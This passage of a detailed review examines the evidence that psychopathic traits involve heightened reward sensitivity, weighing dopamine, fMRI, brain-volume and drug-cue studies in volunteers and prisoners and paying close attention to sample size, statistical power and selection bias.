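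An interval calculated this way will contain the true correlation in about 95% of studies, provided that the volunteers resemble the population and the researchers did not choose the result for its size. Zero lies well outside the interval, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the nucleus accumbens response would share 9% of its variation with impulsive antisociality at a correlation of .30, making it one modest influence among many, and 67% at .82, making it close to a biological marker of the trait. The study is too imprecise to show which is right, but the lower half of the range is more plausible, partly because .63 was the larger of two correlations and partly for reasons that apply to small studies in general.

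The interval for fearless dominance on the right runs from −.42 to .39, so the finding of "no relationship" is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. Fearless dominance also barely overlaps with the interpersonal-affective traits measured by the PCL-R, so neither experiment shows whether callous people respond unusually to reward.

### Rewards that people must earn

Berridge and Robinson argue that a cue for reward attracts a person whether or not it calls for any action. If that attraction is stronger in psychopathy, a cue for free money should attract a person as effectively as a cue for money they have to earn.

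Bjork, Chen and Hommer (2012), in *Psychopathic tendencies and mesolimbic recruitment by cues*, showed 31 healthy adults cues for money they had to earn by responding in time and cues for money they would receive anyway. People with higher PPI scores responded faster to targets only when the targets were worth money. They also had stronger responses in the ventral striatum and anterior cingulate cortex while waiting for a chance to earn a reward. While they waited for money that would come anyway, higher scores instead went with a stronger response in the middle frontal cortex.

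These results support a link between psychopathic traits and reward anticipation. A heightened readiness to act for a reward would explain them better than a heightened attraction to anything that predicts one, and would match Gray's behavioral activation system. Alternatively, people with high scores may have wanted to do well at the task, and the striatal response may have come from preparing to press faster.

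The findings of Bjork and colleagues agree with those of Buckholtz and colleagues about anticipation, but the experiment is not a replication of the earlier one and doesn't confirm that impulsive antisociality is responsible. Bjork and colleagues linked the brain responses to total PPI scores, and a person can reach a high total through fearlessness and social confidence as well as through impulsive antisociality.

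### Larger and less favorable studies

Carré and colleagues (2013) studied a much larger sample (171 people) and analyzed narrower groups of traits, called facets, separately. The facets did not all relate to ventral striatum activity in the same way. People who scored higher on the lifestyle facet, which covers impulsiveness and irresponsibility, had a weaker response to reward. Reward hypersensitivity seems to predict the opposite for these impulsive-antisocial traits.

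Carré and colleagues compared responses to good and bad feedback, whereas Buckholtz and colleagues found their effect before any feedback arrived, so the two results conflict less directly than they appear to. A person could be unusually excited by the prospect of a reward and unusually indifferent once it comes, which would give them reason to go straight on to the next one. But this explanation combines two studies that used different tasks and questionnaires, and a single study would need to find both responses in the same people before it could be accepted. Either way, "a stronger response to reward" is too broad a description of the evidence.

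Results in adolescents are also mixed. According to *Functional Connectivity of the Nucleus Accumbens across Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits*, one link between callous traits and striatal activity during reward anticipation disappeared once researchers accounted for disruptive behavior.

Sutherland and Fishbein (2017) expected people with higher psychopathy scores to have more activity in the striatum while gambling. They tested this in *Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making* by reanalyzing data from 28 people, 12 of whom had formerly abused drugs.

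On each trial, a token was hidden in one of six boxes, some blue and some yellow, and the participant guessed the color. A correct guess won that color's points, and a wrong guess lost the same number. The less common color usually carried more points. For example, if five blue boxes are worth 10 points and one yellow box is worth 90, choosing yellow wins 90 points one time in six and loses 90 the other five times, for an average loss of 60, whereas choosing blue gains about 7 on average. Participants on average learned to avoid such bad bets, choosing the risky color on 24% of the relevant trials in the first run and 18% in the second.

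People with high psychopathy scores learned this less well. Psychopathy scores had no significant relation to risky choices in the first run (r = −.15), but higher scores predicted more risky choices in the second (r = .45), after adjustment for drug use, sex and first-run choices. Because the difference emerged only after many losses, it looks more like punishment insensitivity than a stronger attraction to large rewards, which should have produced a difference from the start.

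The brain results also went against the prediction. In the second run, people with higher scores had less blood flow in the right ventral striatum and the right insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body. They did not have more blood flow in any region. The striatal cluster was exactly the minimum size that counted, 167 voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain).

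However, this experiment has serious weaknesses as a test of Buckholtz and colleagues' model. The points were worth no money. Each blood-flow scan covered a full minute, so it mixed the choices, the waiting and the outcomes. The psychopathy score came from the part of the Levenson questionnaire that measures a selfish, uncaring and manipulative attitude, not the part that measures impulsiveness. Scores also correlated with past drug use at .59, which makes the adjustment for drugs hard to trust. Sutherland and Fishbein call the analysis exploratory. The results do not support the idea that callous people have an overactive striatum, but they do not contradict a link between impulsive antisociality and the anticipation of money.

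*Sex Moderates Reward- and Loss-Related Neural Correlates of Triarchic-Model Traits* offers a closer comparison. Brislin and colleagues gave the monetary incentive delay task to 158 people. If the true correlation between antisocial traits and the response to reward were .30, the bottom of the interval for the original result, a sample of that size would detect it about 97% of the time. A group half as large, such as one sex in an evenly divided sample, would detect it about three quarters of the time.

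However, the associations Brislin and colleagues emphasize all concern loss. Men with more antisocial behavior had lower activity in the left nucleus accumbens while anticipating a loss. Women with more antisocial behavior had lower activity there and in the left amygdala, a region important for fear and other emotions, when they learned that they had lost. Brislin and colleagues conclude that men and women may develop similar traits in different ways.

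Only the result in men fits comfortably with insensitivity to punishment. In this task, a person who sees a loss coming can avoid it by pressing quickly, and the nucleus accumbens often becomes more active in preparation. Lower activity could mean that the threat did not motivate the men very much. Activity in the nucleus accumbens tends to fall after bad news, so the women's lower activity when they lost could mean a stronger reaction to losing. If the sex difference is real, studies that combine men and women may be averaging two different patterns. But findings like this often fail to replicate, because dividing a sample by sex and then by anticipation and outcome creates many comparisons, any of which could reach significance by chance.

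### Other evidence from dopamine chemistry

Dopamine release after amphetamine is only one measure of the dopamine system, and studies that used other measures disagree with one another.

The oldest of these studies measured HVA and 5-HIAA, which are left in spinal fluid after the brain breaks down dopamine and serotonin, respectively. Anckarsäter, Blennow and colleagues (2001), in *CSF studies in violent offenders*, found that psychopathy was associated with higher HVA and lower 5-HIAA in 22 violent offenders awaiting trial. Soderstrom and colleagues (2003), in *New evidence for an association between the CSF HVA:5-HIAA ratio*, repeated the test in another 28 violent and sexual offenders. The ratio of HVA to 5-HIAA correlated with PCL-R scores at .50 and with the behavioral features of psychopathy at .52. In the two groups combined, the association held among the 25 people taking no medication.

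The finding held up in a second sample, which is unusual in this field, and its emphasis on behavior agrees with what Buckholtz and colleagues found. But the ratio is an imprecise measure, because it can be high when the brain uses a lot of dopamine or when it uses little serotonin. Soderstrom and colleagues suspected that a problem with serotonin might be disturbing the dopamine system. Spinal fluid also collects waste from the whole brain, so nobody can trace the HVA to the ventral striatum, let alone to a response to reward.

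Frazier and colleagues report, however, that a study by Gerra and colleagues found reduced sensitivity of dopamine receptors in people with antisocial personalities, whose brains may therefore need more dopamine to get the same effect. That would fit Cloninger's idea of reward seeking as compensation. This result and the finding of extra dopamine release could both be right, because cells that receive a great deal of dopamine often become less sensitive to it. In that case, the extra release and reduced sensitivity might partly cancel out, and measuring only one would not show how strongly a reward affects the person.

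Frazier and colleagues also doubt that this research is about psychopathy itself. Some people with the disorder are impulsive but not aggressive, or the reverse, and the dopamine studies may have found correlates of impulsiveness and aggression instead. The criticism is fair, but it is less of a problem for reward hypersensitivity than for other theories, because reward hypersensitivity is meant to explain impulsive and aggressive behavior. Experiments on rodents give this explanation some support. Dopamine rises during fights, blocking dopamine in the nucleus accumbens makes animals less willing to work for a chance to fight, and mice whose genes slow the removal of dopamine are more aggressive.

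Researchers have learned rather little about psychopathy from studying people's genes. Frazier and colleagues describe one study in which people with two copies of a risk variant of the dopamine receptor gene DRD4 averaged 57.99 on a psychopathy scale, and people with none averaged 55.97. The scale runs from 23 to 115, so the difference is about 2% of its range. Variants of another dopamine gene in the same study had no significant effect.

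### How much dopamine people can make

Impulsive people may also have more dopamine to release because they make more of it. Researchers can test this with a PET tracer that dopamine cells take up and process like the raw material for dopamine. The tracer accumulates faster in people with a greater capacity to make dopamine.

Lawrence and Brooks (2014), in *Ventral striatal dopamine synthesis capacity is associated with individual differences*, used this method with 12 healthy men. They had earlier found that patients with Parkinson's disease who had high dopamine synthesis capacity in the ventral striatum tended to be extravagant with money, but those patients were taking drugs that act on dopamine and can cause reckless spending. The healthy men took no such drugs. Extravagance was measured with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether people often spend until they run out of cash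 or get into debt. It correlated with capacity in the ventral striatum at .78, after adjustment for age and for a tendency to avoid harm. In the upper part of the striatum the correlation was only .28.

A link between dopamine and irresponsible spending would fit the theory well, but the sample had only 12 people. Because Lawrence and Brooks ran four tests, they required a P value below .0125. With 12 people and two adjustments, only a correlation of about .75 or more can meet that threshold, so any significant result had to be very large. When they removed one man with outlying scores, the correlation fell to .71 and the P value rose to .014, which they still describe as significant although it narrowly misses their own threshold. They found no significant relation between dopamine and impulsiveness, but the estimated correlation was .44, and a sample this small cannot show that impulsiveness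 and irresponsible spending differ in their relation to dopamine.

Van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*, provide a much stronger test of the link with impulsiveness. They measured the capacity to make dopamine in 94 healthy volunteers, 66 of whom had completed the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale. The correlation between this capacity in the nucleus accumbens and impulsiveness was −.04. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times as likely if there was no positive correlation as if there was one.

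They also gave all 94 people a questionnaire about sensitivity to reward, named after Gray's behavioral activation system. The correlation in the nucleus accumbens was .18, which was not significant after correction, and the Bayesian analysis favored neither hypothesis. Dopamine may therefore still be weakly related to a strong approach drive. They did not study extravagance, so their results do not refute the finding about spending. The results also do not refute the amphetamine result, because a person might make an ordinary amount of dopamine but release an unusual share of it. They do make it less likely that impulsive people simply make too much dopamine.

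Besides dopamine, researchers have measured glutamate, which excites nerve cells, and GABA, which inhibits them. In *Impaired striatal glutamate/GABA regulation in violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder*, the ratio of glutamate to GABA in the striatum averaged 2.85 in violent offenders with the disorder and 3.16 in people who had not offended. The ratio was almost the same in offenders with psychopathy as in those without it, so the difference seems to be related to antisocial behavior in general and not to the traits that distinguish psychopathy.

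### Why small studies report large correlations

The smallest studies have reported the largest correlations. Chance can produce this pattern even when every researcher is careful, because small samples give unstable estimates and only large estimates reach significance in them.

The table shows how severe the problem is. It treats each study as a correlation between two measures, with the usual significance threshold of .05 and no correction for multiple tests. The last column uses an assumed true correlation of .20, a realistic size for a link between a personality trait and a brain measure.

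| Study | People | Smallest correlation that reaches significance | Chance of detecting a true correlation of .20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and Brooks, dopamine synthesis | 12 | .58 | 9% |
| Buckholtz and colleagues, reward anticipation | 24 | .40 | 15% |
| Bjork and colleagues, reward anticipation | 31 | .36 | 19% |
| Van den Bosch and colleagues, impulsiveness | 66 | .24 | 36% |
| Brislin and colleagues, reward and loss | 158 | .16 | 71% |
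| Carré and colleagues, response to feedback | 171 | .15 | 75% |

If the true correlation between impulsive antisociality and reward anticipation is .20, a study of 24 people would miss it 85% of the time. The rest of the time, the study would find a correlation of at least .40, twice the true value, because nothing smaller would be statistically significant in a sample that size. If journals also prefer positive findings, readers will mostly see the overestimates.

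Van den Bosch and colleagues demonstrated this instability by repeatedly drawing random groups of different sizes from their own volunteers and recalculating the correlations. Among the small groups, the estimates varied so much that two research teams could have reached opposite conclusions about the same population. They cite a similar case in memory research, where studies of 11 and 22 people found that those with better working memory made more dopamine. Later studies, some including many of the same participants, did not find this link.

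All this means that the correlation of .63 is probably too high and that the evidence is thin for how often people cite it, but it doesn't show that the original finding is false. A correlation that large in 24 people would be rare if the true value were zero, and Bjork and colleagues found something similar in a separate sample. Some studies of offenders have also found stronger striatal responses to reward, although Johanson and colleagues report disagreement over which traits are responsible. Murray, Waller and Hyde had seven studies to work with in their 2018 systematic review, too few to compare traits, samples and stages of a reward task all at once.

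The larger studies since 2010 have not settled whether people with impulsive-antisocial traits respond more strongly to the prospect of a reward, because most of them tested something else. Carré and colleagues measured responses to feedback, as did Dickison and colleagues, whose scalp recordings showed no stronger response to winning among the most disinhibited people. Together, these two studies make it unlikely that people with impulsive-antisocial traits respond more strongly to every part of a reward. A stronger response to the prospect of a reward remains plausible, but the correlation is more likely to be modest than large.

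A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would give the monetary incentive delay task to people who had completed the PPI, and would choose in advance to analyze one brain region, one PPI factor and the anticipation period. They would need about 113 people for a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of .30, and about 260 for a correlation of .20. The amphetamine experiment is harder to enlarge because each volunteer needs two PET scans and a dose of the stimulant. None of the later studies described here repeated it, so the claim that people with these traits release more dopamine still depends on the original 30 volunteers.

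## Brain studies of prisoners and forensic patients

Few, if any, of the community volunteers in the reward-scanning studies would have met the criteria for psychopathy. In her dissertation, *Mechanisms of reward circuit function* (2016), Maia Pujara notes that fewer than 1% of American adults meet them, and that the share among volunteers is probably even lower because people with a history of drug use are screened out. Even the low-scoring prisoners she scanned averaged 14.1 on the PCL-R, and she expects typical volunteers to score much lower.

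Researchers can now scan people with severe psychopathic traits because the Mind Research Network, a brain-imaging institute in New Mexico, drives a mobile MRI scanner to prisons. Kent Kiehl, a researcher there, co-authored four of the main studies described below. Those studies share methods and in one case some participants, so they are less independent than separate publications usually are.

### Winning and losing a dollar

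Pujara and colleagues (2014) studied male inmates at a medium-security prison in Wisconsin. Eighteen had PCL-R scores of at least 30, and 23 had scores of 20 or less. The two groups had similar ages, intelligence scores and rates of substance use disorder, and nobody was taking psychiatric medication.

On each trial an inmate saw a white shape, guessed from it which of six colored slot machines would come next, saw the machine, and then won $1, lost $1 or got nothing. His guess had no effect on the money. Everyone received the same sequence of results, and one randomly chosen trial counted toward each inmate's pay. Because nobody could win more by pressing faster, effort is a less likely explanation for differences in brain response than it is in the monetary incentive delay task. But the researchers analyzed brain responses at the moment of the result, so they tested reward receipt, not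 reward anticipation.

Across all inmates, the left ventral striatum was more active after a win than after a neutral result, and less active after a loss. The psychopathic inmates did not differ significantly from the others in their response to wins or losses. However, the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations.

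The researchers then looked for a correlation between PCL-R score and brain response within each group. The confidence intervals in this table were calculated in the same way as those for the volunteer studies.

| Comparison in the left ventral striatum | Other inmates | Psychopathic inmates | 95% interval, psychopathic inmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win minus loss | −.04 | .74 | .42 to .90 |
| Win minus neutral | −.14 | .23 | −.27 to .63 |
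| Loss minus neutral | .02 | −.61 | −.84 to −.20 |

The difference between wins and losses can grow because activity after wins is higher or because activity after losses is lower, so the correlation of .74 is not by itself evidence of reward hypersensitivity. The correlation for wins alone was small and not significant, and Pujara concludes that losses were mainly responsible. The most severely psychopathic inmates therefore stood out mostly on trials when they lost money. If lower activity means that a loss affected them less, the result fits punishment insensitivity at least as well as reward hypersensitivity.

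Lower activity on the loss trials could instead mean a stronger reaction to losing, as it could for the women in Brislin and colleagues' study. The scans cannot show which interpretation is correct, but neither is evidence of a stronger response to winning.

The correlations are also less secure than their P values suggest. Each inmate had only 13 loss trials. PCL-R scores in the psychopathic group ranged only from 30 to 36 (standard deviation 1.7), so small rating errors matter. Korponay, Pujara and colleagues (2017), in *Impulsive-Antisocial Dimension of Psychopathy Linked to Enlargement and Abnormal Functional Connectivity*, had two raters score 10 prisoners and obtained an excellent reliability of .98. In their sample, that implies a typical rating error of about 1 point, which would account for roughly a third of the variation in scores among Pujara's psychopathic inmates. For the observed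 correlation to reach .74 despite that error, the correlation with true severity would have to be about .9, even if the brain measurements contained no error.

The pattern is also unexpected if psychopathic people respond too strongly to reward. Psychopathic and non-psychopathic inmates had similar average responses, but the response rose steeply with severity in the psychopathic group. Inmates who scored just over 30 therefore tended to have a smaller difference between wins and losses than non-psychopathic inmates did, whereas a simple version of reward hypersensitivity predicts a larger one.

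Pujara checked the result against questionnaires from a larger group of inmates, 93 with psychopathy and 117 without. Among the psychopathic inmates, those with higher PCL-R scores reported stronger approach motivation on a scale named after Gray's behavioral activation system (r = .26, with a 95% interval of .06 to .44). The inmates without psychopathy showed no such relationship (r = −.06). Scores on the matching inhibition scale were not significantly related to PCL-R scores in either group.

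This is better evidence for a strong approach drive than the scans are, since it comes from more people and the scale's questions are directly about rewards. But the two measures share only about 7% of their variation, and a man who describes himself as eager for rewards may not have an unusual brain response to them. Pujara suggests that inmates without psychopathy can also be sensitive to reward, but have enough self-control to keep it from affecting their conduct. This would explain why the correlations appear in only one group, but she did not measure self-control, so the idea is untested.

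The effects of punishment are clearer in a task where people must learn from it. In *Punishment and psychopathy* (2015), Gregory, Blair and colleagues scanned 12 violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 20 with the personality disorder alone, and 18 men who had not offended. Participants learned which of two choices usually earned a reward. The better choice later became the worse one, so they had to learn from the new punishments to switch.

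When the psychopathic offenders made punished errors after the reversal, they had more activity than the other groups in the posterior cingulate cortex and anterior insula. They also had less activity in part of the temporal lobe after rewarded correct choices. The first result does not fit well with the idea that psychopathic offenders barely register punishment. They may have registered it but processed it in a way that was less useful for changing their choices. The second result does not support a general excess of response to reward, although the theory does not predict an excess in the temporal lobe. Both findings need replication because the study had only 12 psychopathic offenders.

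### Similar traits with and without a criminal record

*Neural connectivity during reward expectation dissociates psychopathic criminals from non-criminal individuals* (Geurts, 2016) examined the period before a reward arrives, as Buckholtz and colleagues had. The team scanned 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic clinic and 20 people without a criminal record, 10 high in impulsive-antisocial traits and 10 low.

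In an interview with OUPblog, Dirk Geurts said that the brain's reward center responded more strongly in people with many psychopathic traits, whether or not they had committed crimes. His colleague Robbert-Jan Verkes linked the response more to impulsive, egocentric and antisocial traits than to a lack of empathy. Of the findings in offenders, this one most closely matches the original finding in volunteers, because the traits and the stage of the task are similar.

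It also means that a strong reward response is not enough to make someone a criminal, since some of the volunteers had the response but no criminal record. While expecting a reward, the offenders had higher functional connectivity between the striatum and frontal regions than these volunteers did, meaning that activity in these areas rose and fell together more closely.

Geurts and Verkes interpret the difference as a problem of self-control, which would fit approach dominance, in which similar urges lead to different behavior depending on what opposes them. But Geurts told OUPblog that good communication between these regions seems to be necessary for self-control, and the offenders had more of it, which complicates this explanation. Their frontal regions may have been working harder to restrain the urge, or helping to plan how to get the reward. A correlation between two regions cannot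 show which one influences the other, or whether the influence is a restraint.

The sample was also too small to establish that offenders and non-offenders with similar traits respond equally to reward. A comparison of 14 people with 10 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a considerably stronger reward response in the offenders. Verkes said that the differences were within the normal range and meaningful only for groups, so they cannot identify a future offender.

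### Money now or more money later

Prisoners who respond strongly to reward might also be expected to choose a small sum today over a larger one next month. For *Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy* (2017), Hosking, Kastman and colleagues scanned male inmates while they made such choices. Buckholtz led the team, which took a mobile scanner into a prison. The team scanned 49 inmates for about two hours each, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why psychopathic brains overvalue immediate rewards* (2017). The inmates' average PCL-R score was 23.5, according to the review *Neural correlates of aggression in personality disorders*, so the typical participant was well below the cut-off for psychopathy.

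To study such choices, researchers estimate how much each offer is worth to the person at the moment of choosing. A common formula is

V = A / (1 + k × D)

where A is the amount of money, D is the delay in days and k is the person's impatience. Suppose that someone can have $20 today or $40 in 30 days. If k is 0.01, the later sum is worth about $31 to him now, and he waits. If k is 0.05, it is worth $16, and he takes the $20. Researchers fit a model of this kind to a person's choices, then look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with the value of the offers.

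In inmates with higher psychopathy scores, activity in the nucleus accumbens rose more steeply with the value they personally placed on an offer. This is a more specific result than a large response to money in general. HuffPost's *The brains of psychopaths may be wired differently than yours* (2017) adds that the researchers controlled for age and history of substance abuse.

A stronger value signal does not by itself make anyone impatient. In the weighted-choice model, doubling the weight on reward doubles the value of both sums, so the person with a k of 0.01 would compare $40 with about $62 and still wait. The extra weight would change the choice only if it applied mainly to rewards available soon. The brain result therefore supports a strong appetitive drive, but the headline claim that psychopathic people overvalue immediate rewards also needs evidence about impatience.

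Hosking and colleagues also measured functional connectivity while the inmates were at rest. Inmates with higher psychopathy scores had a weaker connection between the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe that helps people evaluate options. Across the sample, a stronger connection went with a weaker value signal, as would happen if the prefrontal region restrained the accumbens. This relationship disappeared as psychopathy scores rose. Inmates with a weaker connection or a stronger value signal had more convictions.

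The researchers infer that the prefrontal cortex fails to regulate the reward signal. This resembles the loss of inhibition that Buckholtz and colleagues proposed as a second cause of excess dopamine. The correlation with convictions makes the finding more relevant to crime than a correlation with questionnaire scores would, but the crimes came before the scans. Years of drug use or imprisonment could have affected both the connection and the number of convictions.

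Evidence from brain damage also complicates the explanation. Pujara gave the monetary incentive delay task to five patients who had lost much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to tumors and surgery. If this region mainly restrains the ventral striatum, the patients' striatum should have responded more strongly than healthy people's to the prospect of money. It responded more weakly, and it was also smaller. Yet other researchers have found that damage to the same region makes people more impatient for money, so a person can choose impulsively without an overactive striatum. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to do more than restrain the striatum, although five patients are few and lifelong psychopathy may differ from the effects of damage in adulthood.

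Another prison experiment is consistent with weak restraint but does not involve the reward response. *Reduced engagement of the anterior cingulate cortex in the dishonest decision-making* (2018) describes how 67 inmates had repeated chances to win money by cheating on a prediction task. As the researchers expected, psychopathic inmates had less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which detects conflict between competing responses. These inmates may have felt less conflict between wanting the money and following the rule, either because their motives against cheating were weak or because their urge to cheat was so strong that they decided quickly.

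Researchers disagree about which traits go with these brain differences. In a review of MRI studies, Johanson and colleagues report that Hosking's team attributed its results particularly to the interpersonal-affective traits. Geurts attributed the stronger reward response to the impulsive-antisocial traits, as Buckholtz and colleagues had in volunteers. The study by Buckholtz and colleagues does not contradict Hosking's result, because it could not rule out a link with coldness and manipulation. If that link is real, the reward account cannot apply only to impulsive people.

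Activity in the ventral striatum also has other causes. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, psychopathic participants with stronger interpersonal-affective traits had more activity there when they imagined someone else in pain. The researchers suggest that these participants may have found the other person's distress pleasant or exciting. The task involved no money, so a link between these traits and striatal activity does not have to come from an excessive desire for ordinary rewards.

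### The size of the striatum

Structural scans avoid the problem of choosing a task, because participants only have to lie still. In 2010 Glenn and colleagues compared 22 psychopathic people with 22 controls, all recruited through temporary employment agencies, and found that the striatum was 9.6% larger in the psychopathic group. Choy and colleagues (2022) recruited 120 adults the same way and found a difference of about 10%. Stimulation seeking and impulsiveness accounted for about half of the link between psychopathy and striatum size. Adrian Raine worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent replication.

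Korponay and colleagues did the largest of these studies in prison, with 124 inmates, 41 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Higher total scores went with a larger nucleus accumbens. Higher impulsive-antisocial scores went with greater volume in several parts of the striatum, but the interpersonal-affective traits had no consistent relationship with striatal volume. The researchers adjusted for age, race, head size and substance use disorder. Twelve of the inmates had also been in Pujara's study.

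The researchers measured every brain with two computer programs, whose measurements agreed only moderately. With both programs, total scores were linked to the accumbens, and impulsive-antisocial traits were linked to the right putamen, which is part of the upper striatum. But impulsive-antisocial traits predicted the size of the whole accumbens with only one program. The evidence linking those traits to the accumbens, the region most important to the reward account, is therefore weaker than the study's title suggests.

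A later review, *Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population* (Korponay and Koenigs, 2021), covered 11 studies of brain structure and impulsive-antisocial traits in samples that included people with psychopathy. Five linked these traits to more gray matter in the striatum, although one of the five also linked them to less in another part of it. The review also covered 21 studies of impulsiveness in healthy adults, none of which found a relationship with the striatum. Impulsive people in the general population tended to have less gray matter in the prefrontal cortex, while people with strong impulsive-antisocial traits in the psychopathy studies tended to have more.

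Korponay and Koenigs conclude that severe impulsiveness in psychopathy may have a different cause from ordinary impulsiveness, and they caution against using community samples to study it. If they are right, the volunteer experiments provide little evidence about psychopathic prisoners. But the two sets of studies measured impulsiveness differently. Healthy adults filled in the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, while trained raters scored the prisoners on a checklist that includes juvenile delinquency and many kinds of crime. When Korponay and Koenigs gave both measures to 49 inmates, the scores correlated at only .33. The contrast between the two sets of findings may partly reflect the difference between feeling impulsive and having a long criminal history.

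The size of a brain region is weak evidence about how it functions. A structural MRI scan measures the volume of tissue, which includes nerve cells, their branches, supporting cells and blood vessels, but not how much dopamine the cells release or how they respond to a possible reward. A larger region could be more responsive, but it could also be larger because it works inefficiently, or because something else affected its growth.

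In Pujara's study of inmates, the psychopathic group had no enlargement of the accumbens on average. Within that group, more severe psychopathy was associated with a larger right accumbens (r = .56), but this was one of eight regions tested, and the result would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. In that same region, the group as a whole had slightly less volume than the other inmates. The reward account also requires that inmates with a larger accumbens respond more strongly to winning, and Pujara did not report this.

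### Responses to drug cues

Drugs offer another test, because psychopathic people use them heavily and the effects of drugs depend on the dopamine system. If psychopathy involves a general excess of "wanting," psychopathic people should respond especially strongly to the sight of a familiar drug.

In *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders*, Cope, Vincent and colleagues (2014) scanned 137 inmates, 93 of them women, who had been dependent on methamphetamine, cocaine or heroin. The inmates looked at drug-related pictures, such as a hand holding a syringe, and neutral pictures, such as clouds, and rated their craving after each one. The drug pictures activated the striatum and other regions involved in craving, but less so in people with higher PCL-R scores. This negative relationship was strongest for the impulsive-antisocial traits, for which the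 reward account most clearly predicts a stronger response.

Unlike their brain responses, the inmates' own ratings of craving were slightly higher in people with higher psychopathy scores, though the correlation of .16 was not significant. The evidence is also weaker for the nucleus accumbens than for other parts of the striatum, because the result there was not significant after correction. The average PCL-R score was about 20 and none of the women reached 30, the usual cut-off, so the study mostly concerns differences below that level. Still, a weaker response in 137 people is difficult to reconcile with an excessive response to every kind of reward cue.

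A second study repeated the task with 54 adolescent male offenders, most of whom had a stimulant use disorder, and again found weaker responses in those with more psychopathic traits. *Neuroimaging Metrics of Drug and Food Processing in Cocaine-Dependence* (Denomme, Simard and Shane, 2018) describes this replication and notes that, because both studies used neutral comparison pictures, their results cannot show whether psychopathic people respond less to drugs in particular or less to all rewards.

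Denomme and colleagues showed people on probation or parole videos of cocaine and food. Among the cocaine-dependent participants, those with higher PCL-R scores showed a larger difference between their responses to the two kinds of video in the right insula and left amygdala. Those with stronger interpersonal-affective traits also showed a larger difference in the right ventral striatum. Impulsive-antisocial traits were not related to this difference in any region.

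When the researchers examined the drug and food videos separately, the significant result in the ventral striatum was a weaker response to food (r = −.29). The larger difference between the two responses in that region is therefore not clear evidence of hypersensitivity to drugs. If these participants were hypersensitive to rewards in general, they should have responded more strongly to food as well. They seem instead to have found fewer kinds of reward attractive, which also happens in addiction without psychopathy.

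Among cocaine-dependent people with lower PCL-R scores, those who had used hard drugs for longer showed a stronger response to drug videos relative to food videos in the caudate, part of the upper striatum (r = .61). Among those with higher scores, the correlation was −.37, just short of significance. Denomme and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may begin with a strong response to drugs and lose it sooner as the novelty wears off.

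Their explanation could reconcile the drug-cue results with the amphetamine experiment, whose volunteers had no history of drug problems. Jauk and Dieterich had reached a similar conclusion from earlier studies. But each study scanned people only once, and people with different drug histories may have differed before they took any drugs. Nobody has followed psychopathic users over time to see whether a strong response fades.

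### Drug histories, medication and selection by imprisonment

Drug use also affects the other prison studies. In Korponay's sample, 80% of the inmates had a history of substance abuse or dependence, and those with higher psychopathy scores tended to have more severe histories (r = .34 for total scores and .39 for impulsive-antisocial traits). Researchers usually adjust for a diagnosis, but a diagnosis of dependence doesn't distinguish someone who drank heavily for two years from someone who injected heroin for twenty.

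Adjusting for drug use may also fail if drug use and psychopathy change each other's effects. *Psychopathy and Corticostriatal Connectivity* studied people with and without methamphetamine dependence and found that the relationship between psychopathic traits and brain connectivity depended on drug use. Subtracting an average drug effect cannot remove this interaction. If a strong reward response leads people to take drugs, their drug history is also partly a result of the trait being studied, so adjusting for it can remove some of the effect researchers are looking for.

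Schiffer and colleagues compared violent offenders with non-offenders, and included men with and without substance use disorders in both groups. The offenders had a larger left nucleus accumbens, while substance use disorders were linked mainly to less gray matter in the prefrontal cortex, so the enlargement does not seem to result from drug use alone. But each of the four groups had only 12 to 14 men, and the researchers measured brain structure, not response to reward.

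Antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors and can alter both the response to reward and the size of the striatum, so Pujara and Korponay excluded everyone taking psychiatric medication, and Cope and colleagues excluded people taking antipsychotics. These exclusions make the results easier to interpret, but they also leave out many people who have other psychiatric problems alongside psychopathy. Forensic hospitals treat such patients, so results from prisons may not apply to them.

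Imprisonment can also change how much a reward is worth to someone. Cope and colleagues paid their participants $1 an hour, the normal rate for prison labor in that system, so a $1 win may mean much more to an inmate than to a volunteer outside. This difference affects everyone in a study of inmates from the same prison, but researchers who compare people in a secure clinic with free citizens, as Geurts did, could mistake it for a difference in the brain.

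Using other prisoners as the comparison group creates a different problem. Pujara's non-psychopathic inmates had also committed serious crimes, and some may have done so because they respond too strongly to reward. The comparison therefore tests whether psychopathic prisoners respond more strongly than other prisoners, not more strongly than most people. Gregory and colleagues had a better design in this respect because they included both other offenders and men who had not offended. Murray, Lopez-Duran and colleagues (2022), in *Antisocial behavior is associated with reduced frontoparietal activity to loss*, cite a meta-analysis that found no difference in reward-related brain response between people high in antisocial behavior and controls. That pooled average could still hide a difference in one group of traits or one stage of a task.

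Studying only prisoners can even create a correlation that does not exist in the wider population. In a hypothetical group of 100 men, 25 have both a strong drive for reward and weak self-control, 25 have only the strong drive, 25 have only weak self-control and 25 have neither, so the two traits are unrelated. If everyone with at least one of the traits goes to prison, half of the 50 prisoners with a strong drive have weak self-control, compared with all 25 prisoners without a strong drive. Researchers who studied only the prisoners would conclude that a strong drive goes with better self-control.

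Selection into prison is less tidy in reality, but it could still hide or reverse links between reward, restraint and concern for others. This may partly explain why results in prisoners and volunteers disagree. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, for example, psychopathic offenders had reduced connectivity between many brain regions, but psychopathic traits in a community sample did not show a clearly similar pattern. To separate the effects of traits from those of selection, researchers would need to scan people before any of them went to prison, or recruit people with severe psychopathy who have never been convicted. Geurts's non-criminal group was a step towards the second approach, but it included only 10 people with high trait scores.

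## Behavioral tasks that separate reward seeking from weak avoidance

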